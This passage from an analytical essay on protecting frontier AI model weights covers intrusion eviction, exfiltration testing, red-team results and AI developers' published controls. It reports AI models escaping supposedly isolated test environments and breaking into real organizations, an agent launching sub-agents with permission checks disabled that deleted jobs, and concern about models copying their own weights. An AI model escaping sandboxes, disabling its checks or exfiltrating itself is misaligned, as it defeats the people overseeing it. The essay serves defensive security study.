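T-Mobile has the best-documented success against Salt Typhoon. In late 2024 its engineers noticed unauthorized users running commands on its routers, apparently to learn the network's layout. Jeff Simon, the company's security chief, said the behavior was unusual, though not "inherently malicious," and that some of the commands matched what was known of the group (Insurance Journal, 2024).

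According to eSecurity Planet's *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers*, T-Mobile's security team searched for months before finding the activity, which it traced to a router belonging to another telecom company. Simon and three colleagues then went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). With the cable cut, the intruders could not use stolen passwords to reconnect through it.

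T-Mobile says the intruders posed as a trusted router at the edge of its network and never got beyond its network devices to customers' calls and texts. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) notes that the company's report has too little technical detail for outsiders to check this. If T-Mobile's account is accurate, it had an easier job than most victims, because it caught the intruders early and they came through a single connection.

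Other carriers had more to clean up. The Wall Street Journal reported the intrusions at AT&T and Verizon in October 2024, and AT&T was still "monitoring and remediating" its networks in late December, according to Fortune (2024). The group had been in one network for over three years, long enough to collect logins for many devices. CISA's eviction guidance also requires disconnecting from the outside world for several days, which phone companies can't do.

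Carriers connect to one another, so a company can clean its own network while the intruder remains in a connected one. When T-Mobile cut off the provider that the attack came from, Simon warned that the provider's network might still be compromised (ITPro, *T-Mobile security chief insists its defenses stood up to attacks*). *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a bipartisan congressional finding that three Chinese state carriers still had equipment and network links in the United States, which the House report ties to the Salt Typhoon hack. An AI developer has similar connections, such as those to its cloud provider and the contractors who maintain its data centers, and it should be able to cut off each of them without stopping its own work.

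### If the records can't settle whether the secret left

Evicting an intruder ends its access, but the company still has to work out whether the intruder has already stolen the model weights. If the intruder arrived before the oldest log, investigators may never find out.

Daily totals of the data sent over an enclave's only outbound link can help show whether an intruder copied out a model. Three years of totals take up only about 1,100 numbers. Suppose the totals add up to 100 gigabytes over the longest period the intruder could have been inside. A two-terabyte model compressed sixteenfold is 125 gigabytes, so that copy can't have left through the link, but a copy compressed a hundredfold is only 20 gigabytes and could have. The totals can't rule out theft if the intruder was able to change the meter, or if the file left another way, such as on a drive or from a backup outside the enclave.

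In response to the SolarWinds campaign, CISA told agencies that couldn't confirm all activity on their accounts was harmless to proceed as if the intruder had the highest-level credentials on the affected server. A developer should apply the same rule to its model weights. If an intruder had access to the weights and a way to move that much data out during a period with no reliable records, the developer should assume that the intruder has a working copy. It should date the theft from the first day it could have happened and follow its plan for a confirmed theft.

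A developer that assumes its weights were stolen after every poorly recorded break-in will sometimes be wrong, and it would soon lose credibility if it announced a theft each time. It can therefore require less evidence for private steps than for public ones. Destroying old keys and warning the government do little harm if the weights turn out to be safe, and the warning can include an estimate of how likely the theft is.

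## Testing whether containment holds

A network diagram shows only the connections its designers intended. Before a company relies on an enclave, or on a network it has rebuilt after an eviction, it needs to know whether an intruder could find another way through and whether anyone would notice. The most direct test is to have skilled people attack the enclave or network.

### Running an assumed-breach exercise

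In an assumed-breach exercise, the testers start inside the network. A developer with a two-terabyte model could set one up like this:

1. **Starting access.** The testers get a researcher's laptop and account on the ordinary network. In later rounds they get an administrator's account, or a chance to slip a malicious program into the enclave's approval process.
2. **Target.** They have to copy a dummy file to a machine outside the company. The file is as large as the real weights, and staff store and guard it in the same way.
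3. **Rules.** Two or three employees, whom CISA calls trusted agents, know about the exercise, but the security team doesn't. The testers never touch the real weights, and they stop if a trusted agent tells them to.
4. **Records.** The testers log how long they took to reach the file, which boundaries they crossed and how, and how much data they got out. The trusted agents log when the first alert went off and when someone acted on it.

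Testers who start outside may spend most of their time on the perimeter, and the result can depend on luck. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month test of a critical infrastructure organization in which testers sent tailored phishing emails to 13 employees. One employee ran the malicious files, but a security control that the testers didn't know about blocked them. The testers then found a web shell, a hidden page for running commands on a server, that earlier security testing had probably left behind. About two weeks after using it to get in, they controlled a domain controller. Without the web shell, they might have given the organization a good report and missed how poorly protected its internal network was.

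### Trying to get data out

NIST's control SC-7(10), *Prevent Exfiltration*, calls for exfiltration tests but lets organizations decide how often to run them. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Prévention de l'exfiltration* (2026) calls for a test every year or after any significant change. A rule for suppliers reproduced by myctrl.tools, a website that lists security controls, also requires yearly tests, which must cover both authorized and covert channels.

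For a model developer, the authorized channel is the link that carries the model's answers. Testers would fill it with dummy data from every server at once to check that the egress cap applies to their combined traffic. A covert channel is one that nobody meant to carry data, such as the requests machines send to look up internet addresses. Testers would try to send the file out through each such route from a machine inside the enclave, and also through the log collector, the backup system and the servers' management controllers.

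CISA's testers have shown how easily data can leave an ordinary network. In the three-month test, they sent out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data, according to AttackIQ's *Response to CISA Advisory AA24-326A* (2024). In another test, a bug in one of their tools generated eight gigabytes of traffic in a single afternoon, and CISA reports that the organization's monitoring did not classify it as unusual. CISA doesn't say how much of that traffic was outbound. If all of it was, an intruder sending data at that rate could remove a two-terabyte model, compressed sixteenfold, in about 16 afternoons.

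### Five months inside a federal agency

That second test was part of CISA's SILENTSHIELD program, in which testers imitate state hackers by attacking a federal civilian agency for months without warning its defenders. The 2023 assessment lasted about eight months, and CISA described in a 2024 advisory how the testers crossed one boundary after another.

| Boundary | How the testers crossed it |
|---|---|
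| From the internet to a group of servers running the Solaris operating system | A known flaw in a web server that the agency hadn't updated |
| Between the Solaris servers, including some with no internet access | An old administrator account with a weak password, then a password captured from the agency's own vulnerability scanner |
| Into the Windows network | A phishing email, after an attempt from the Solaris servers failed |
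| From a workstation to Windows servers | A former employee's password file on an open shared drive |
| From the servers to a domain controller | The stolen session of a domain administrator who had logged in to a shared machine |
| Into another agency | A trust relationship between the two networks, and a weak password |

The agency had some of the protections that earlier sections recommend. It gave different kinds of administrator separate login machines, but server and domain administrators sometimes shared one, which the testers exploited. Its identity system blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials, so the testers used accounts that staff had never enrolled in it. Two of the most useful accounts had passwords more than eight years old.

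The testers held the Solaris servers for months without getting into Windows from there. CISA attributes this to a lack of Windows credentials, and the testers later showed that they could cross undetected once they had some. In this case, separate accounts did more to stop them than the network boundary did. That supports giving a critical zone its own identity system, although a more patient intruder might have got into Windows by guessing one of the agency's weak passwords.

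After five months, the testers told the security team about the attack. The team did not appear to be investigating it, but the agency had not missed everything:

- Security software had quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the first phishing file, but staff didn't always review its alerts.
- System administrators spent weeks looking into strange traffic without telling the security team. The testers saw them doing it and reinstalled their tools elsewhere.
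- Staff discussed investigations through accounts on the network the testers controlled.
- The detection rules were in a folder that any user could read, so the testers could see where to hide.

Trusted agents should therefore record the first alert and the first response separately. A company that recorded only the alert would conclude that it had caught the phishing attack at once. The five months are also a minimum, because the testers might have stayed longer if CISA had not ended the secrecy.

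### Other published tests

In the three-month test, the defenders did better once CISA officially told them about the flaw the testers had used. They declared an incident a week later and, over several weeks, cut the testers back to four machines. The trusted agents then agreed with the testers that the defenders would stop blocking them and only watch. That let the testers explore further, but it ended the measurement of how well the defenders could resist. A company that wants both the measurement and the further exploration should finish measuring before it tells its defenders to stop blocking.

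CISA reports that the testers found no path to the organization's industrial control network, although they could alter data that came from it. This is one of the few published cases in which a boundary held, but the testers had only three months and may have missed a path.

Other tests had similar results. CISA (2023) described testers who moved between distant sites of a large organization with mature security. In August 2026 it published the results of two simultaneous tests, one in government services and one in the water sector, according to Breached.company (2026). The testers took full control of both Windows domains and got into both cloud environments. One security team began isolating machines within minutes. Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) reported that the other team never detected the breach, but eWEEK's *CISA Red Team Tests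 Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported that it received alerts and largely let the attack continue. Both accounts could be true if alerts went off but, as at the federal agency, staff didn't always review them.

The faster team still lost its domain, so a quick response isn't enough if an intruder's first few steps already lead to the most valuable systems. These tests don't show how often such attacks succeed, because CISA chooses which assessments to publish and has a reason to pick those with the most lessons.

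### Isolation that wasn't there

AI developers measure how well their models can hack by having them attack fictional companies in test environments. The security company Irregular ran some of these tests. In 2026, several developers discovered that test machines they had relied on to be isolated had been connected to the internet all along, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access. Some models broke into real organizations.

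According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs that July. The review found break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. The two organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. The review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and when Anthropic (2026) checked those, it found a fourth break-in, from January. The boundary had therefore failed about six months before anyone discovered the failure.

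Other developers found the same failure. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI (2026) gave the same cause for one of its incidents. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported Google's statement that, during a test that May, its model had accessed three websites it took to be part of the test.

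Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one test scenario in which internet access was "unintentionally made available." Anthropic wrote that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the fault was probably in a setup that several scenarios shared, and fixing a single scenario would not have been enough.

Irregular also explained that the fault was hard to spot because incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Someone who watched 100 simulations would have had at most about a 1% chance of seeing one. But a short program that tried to open a public website from inside the environment would have exposed an open connection on its first run.

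Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now wants its outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. An enclave needs the same routine, because one mistaken firewall change can open a route that didn't exist at the last yearly test.

A connection check wouldn't catch every failure. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a different test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. That environment had no open route until the models made one, so the check would have passed. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* likewise separates escapes from other failures. To find flaws like the one the models exploited, a tester has to attack the software that enforces the boundary.

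### What a passed test proves

Suppose ten teams try to steal the dummy file and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10),

or about 26%. If the true success rate were higher than that, ten straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, the tests rule out only rates above 26%. A design that fails one time in ten would still pass all ten tests 35% of the time.

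| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The length of each attempt matters too. If the ten attempts lasted 30 days each, they add up to 300 days without a success, which is compatible with a daily chance of about 1%. An intruder who stayed for 393 days, the average in the BRICKSTORM cases, would then succeed with a probability of

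1 − exp(−0.01 × 393),

or about 98%. To show at the same confidence that such an intruder has at most a 5% chance, the testers would need about 63 years of failed attempts. The calculation assumes that the daily chance stays constant, and a real intruder might run out of ideas or learn from each failure. Either way, a month-long test says little about a year-long stay.

Real attempts aren't independent either, because testers share training and tools, so ten teams may all overlook the same flaw. Test teams are also much weaker than the 1,000-expert operation that the SL5 Task Force designs for. They normally can't bribe a technician, tamper with a chip before delivery or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to take part. CISA's testers promptly reported the flaw they used to enter the federal agency and left the agency's logs intact, which a spy wouldn't do.

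A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. One successful theft during a test proves that a route exists, and a state could probably use it too. A company should therefore choose the tests most likely to find a problem. Ten attempts from different starting points, by teams with different skills, are more useful than ten repeats of the same attack.

### Proofs and AI testers

Formal verification avoids the sampling problem because a proof covers every possible input. RAND's proposed data center for finished models relies on it. Software can also calculate from the full set of firewall rules whether any permitted path leads out of the enclave.

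But a proof covers only what engineers specified. If someone has connected a machine that the engineers didn't describe, as in the 2026 test environments, the enclave can be open even though the proof is correct. Proving that a firewall enforces its rules wouldn't have stopped the SILENTSHIELD testers either, because they mostly used valid passwords over connections that the rules allowed.

AI testers work on the live system, and a company can run them after every change. Since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes, the isolated environments where models run. It now asks outside testers to have the model under evaluation study the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with no internet access. Ideally this happens inside a second sandbox, because a model that escaped would otherwise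 be on a real network.

The evidence so far suggests that AI testers are good at finding practical mistakes. Anthropic searched records of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various misconfigurations, but it found none that had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. OpenAI's July incident shows that models can also find unknown flaws. Neither case shows how many flaws the models missed, and no published study appears to compare AI testers with formal verification on the same system.

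Many failed attempts by one AI model can be weak evidence that containment holds, because every run shares the model's blind spots. A developer could run 300 attempts overnight, and if they all failed, the table would seem to put the success rate below 1%. But if the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its enclave has a flaw the model can't find, that 10% remains however many runs fail. The developer would learn more by switching to a different model or a human team, and it should repeat the tests whenever a stronger model becomes available, since attackers may soon be using one too.

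## What AI developers' protections cover today

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed public accounts of a developer's defenses. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, Anthropic aims its protections at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not at sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier AI developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

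### Ten controls

Anthropic names ten controls, which the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) also lists with short descriptions. How well they would work against a state intruder depends largely on details that those descriptions leave out.

| Control | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | How low the limit is, and whether all sites share it |
| A second employee's approval for access to weights | Whether both approvals rely on the same sign-on system |
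| Only approved software on employees' devices | Which rules apply to servers |
| Hardware security keys for login | How the company guards its token-signing keys |
| Access only from approved devices | Whether anyone would notice an intruder on an approved device |
| No storage of weights outside the security perimeter | How many copies exist inside it |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Whether refresh tokens expire as quickly |
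| Network segmentation | Which machines can reach the weights |
| Central security monitoring | How long the company keeps its logs |
| No privileged requests from unapproved networks | What would stop a request from a hacked machine on an approved one |

Anthropic wrote in February that its bandwidth limits make theft "more time-consuming and detectable." The hardware cap in the draft SL5 standard doesn't depend on detection. Anthropic's list of controls also omits decoys, checks on the model's answers, and a separate identity system for the weights. The company calls the listed controls "notable," so it may have others, and it would have good reason not to disclose decoys.

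In August, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but the public version omits the caveats and doesn't identify the six. In February, it had marked a redaction on only one control, the two-person approval. The company may have found more weaknesses since then or documented them more fully. Keeping them secret is reasonable because an intruder could exploit them, but readers should assume that the public list makes the controls look stronger than they are.

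### Who counts as an insider

Under Anthropic's February definition, an insider is sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An intruder who takes over such a person's account gets the same access, so the exclusion covers an intruder like the one in the storage example.

Cloud providers complicate the definition of an insider because their staff run some of the machines that hold the weights. A critic's post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that these staff could steal the weights without a state's backing or a new chain of flaws, and that an earlier version of the company's policy had therefore promised to stop such theft. The February version doesn't specify whether a provider's employees count as insiders.

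AI agents can also act as insiders, and Anthropic has disclosed a case in which it couldn't see what some of them were doing. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company neither logged nor monitored that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Staff found out when one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, according to ai.rud.is, though its monitoring of AI use still has gaps on sensitive clusters. That monitoring is separate from the security logs, so the case doesn't prove that a human thief would go unseen.

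US Representative Casar's office wrote in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered the question of which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

### What outsiders have checked

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue harmful aims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. This kind of review can test the company's reasoning but can't establish whether its controls on model weights work.

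In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's risk report but didn't. The commentator was also unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

The public knows of other assessments only secondhand. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times cited security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic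 Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3. Anonymous sources are weak evidence for an exact level. But the rating fits Anthropic's own account of its protections, because RAND's SL3 includes insiders and Anthropic's account excludes those with access to the weights.

The newspaper's ratings cover only those two companies. For Google DeepMind and other developers, outsiders have to rely mostly on written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every developer whose policy it compared had committed to protecting weights from increasingly capable thieves as its models became more dangerous. These commitments describe what a company will do at some future threshold, and are not evidence of its current defenses.

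### Promises that depend on rivals

In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep at least its current protections. For the whole industry, it recommends security of roughly SL4 once a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or could automate AI research. It won't commit to that level unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

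There is a good argument for treating weight theft as a shared problem, because a state needs to rob only one developer. Suppose five companies hold equally capable models, and each faces the earlier rate of 0.05 thefts per year. The chance that at least one of them loses a model within five years is

1 − exp(−5 × 0.05 × 5),

or about 71%. If one company makes theft impossible, the chance falls only to 63%. If all five halve their risk, it falls to 46%.

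A critic can reply that the models aren't equally capable and that a state seeking the best one will target the leader, so the leader's defenses matter more than this calculation suggests. Anthropic partly accepts this. It has promised that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead on a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

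Anthropic also promises "moonshot" projects to find unconventional defenses against the best-resourced attackers when AI can automate the company's research. It plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats from people and models. The commitment to fund the moonshot projects is firmer than the one to reach SL4, but the projects may not succeed. Under an unusual exemption in the policy, developers would not have to defend against an attacker, even a state, that was itself bound by a credible safety regime. An enforceable agreement between countries could therefore lower the level of security developers need.

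### Can a developer keep the file from a state?

In 2024 RAND judged that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would need government help to do so. Skeptics go further and doubt that anyone can protect a file in constant use from a top-priority state operation. A commercial model is in the memory of many machines at several sites, day and night. The state needs to succeed only once, on any of these machines, while the model still matters, and it can bribe a technician or alter a chip if hacking fails.

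Anthropic's own August forecast supports the skeptics. The company expects defense to get harder as developers add computing sites run by providers with uneven security, and as AI improves attackers' abilities faster than it improves defenses. It also expects thieves to turn to the weights as developers close the easier ways of getting at a model.

Supporters of containment can argue that an intruder who gets in may still fail to steal an internal model, because a tight cap on outgoing data could stretch the theft over years. They can also cite the SL5 Task Force's enclave, planned for 2028 or 2029, and RAND's data center for finished models, which RAND says developers could build now.

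The skeptics' best response is that these designs succeed by giving up constant use, since neither could serve the general public. The skeptics have the better case about a model that millions of customers use, but containment is plausible, though unproven, for one that stays inside the company.

Anthropic already has a model it does not plan to release, called Model 2, which it considers somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, according to thezvi. The company would lose no customers by putting a model like this in a strict enclave, though the enclave would slow the researchers and agents who use the model. A developer that waits until 2028 to build an enclave would leave today's internal models without that protection.

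### Copying a model through its answers

Even a perfect enclave has to let the model's answers out, and a rival can use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic has accused seven Chinese competitors, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of doing this to its models since February 2026.

Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and they meaningfully improve a model's skill at coding, hacking or biology. An egress cap would not prevent this. If each transcript is 50 kilobytes, 10,000 of them total 500 megabytes, which would cross a link capped at one megabyte per second in about eight minutes. Checking outputs against a trusted copy of the model would not catch the attack either, because the transcripts contain genuine answers.

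Developers can make a model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows customers summaries of a model's reasoning, and for Claude Fable 5 it also has a smaller model paraphrase the comments the model writes between steps of a task. When Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts, they gained clearly less skill in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

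Protecting the weights is worthwhile even though rivals can copy a model through distillation, because distillation passes on only some of the model's abilities and the developer can close the accounts involved once it notices them. Someone who steals the weights has the complete model and needs no account. Anthropic acknowledges that stronger defenses against distillation also make the weights a more attractive target, so a developer should strengthen both kinds of protection together.

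People sometimes get unrestricted use of a model without copying anything. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, which gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and said that nobody had reached the weights.

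A much larger gap involved authorized users. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the company from recording what they would have flagged. A later search of the stored conversations found no worrying misuse, and Anthropic argues that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use.

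### Stolen ideas and recruited staff

A state can also steal the methods for building a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights, and they cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, the computing power needed falls to about one twenty-third in three years. A thief would gain less than that, because researchers published many of those advances.

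Insights are harder to contain than weights because they are small and widely spread. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an employee can give one away in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence (using people as sources) as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

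Their main remedy is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. A recruited or threatened researcher can then reveal only that knowledge. But researchers also learn less from one another, so a company might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at a much lower level.

Weight security still matters when insights leak. A state with the methods needs data, chips and months of training to build its own model, while one with the weights can start using them at once. Some insights can be read from the weights, so protecting the weights also protects some of the insights.

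Intruders could also try to get the file by recruiting an employee, but the enclave's rules still help because one employee can't approve a copy alone. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the industry, calling for limits on every insider, including the chief executive.

### Orders from a government

A government can use a lawful order instead of breaking in. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls, three days after releasing them. It restored access on July 1, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to a notice that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic didn't have to hand over any weights, but the case shows how quickly a state can control what a developer does with a model.

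If a government ordered a developer to hand over the weights, the company's own staff would open the enclave, so every security control could work as intended without preventing the transfer. A government could also order a cloud provider to hand over a copy it holds. Each country where a developer stores its weights adds another government that could issue such an order. A developer can reduce this exposure by storing the weights in fewer countries, or by keeping the decryption keys outside the country that holds the encrypted copy, though running the model there would still require a key.

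A government may have good grounds for such an order, for instance if it believes a model is dangerous and its developer is careless. A developer that wants SL5 protection will probably need that government's help. Before accepting that help, the developer could negotiate terms, such as which court must approve an order and whether officials may copy the weights or only use the model under supervision.
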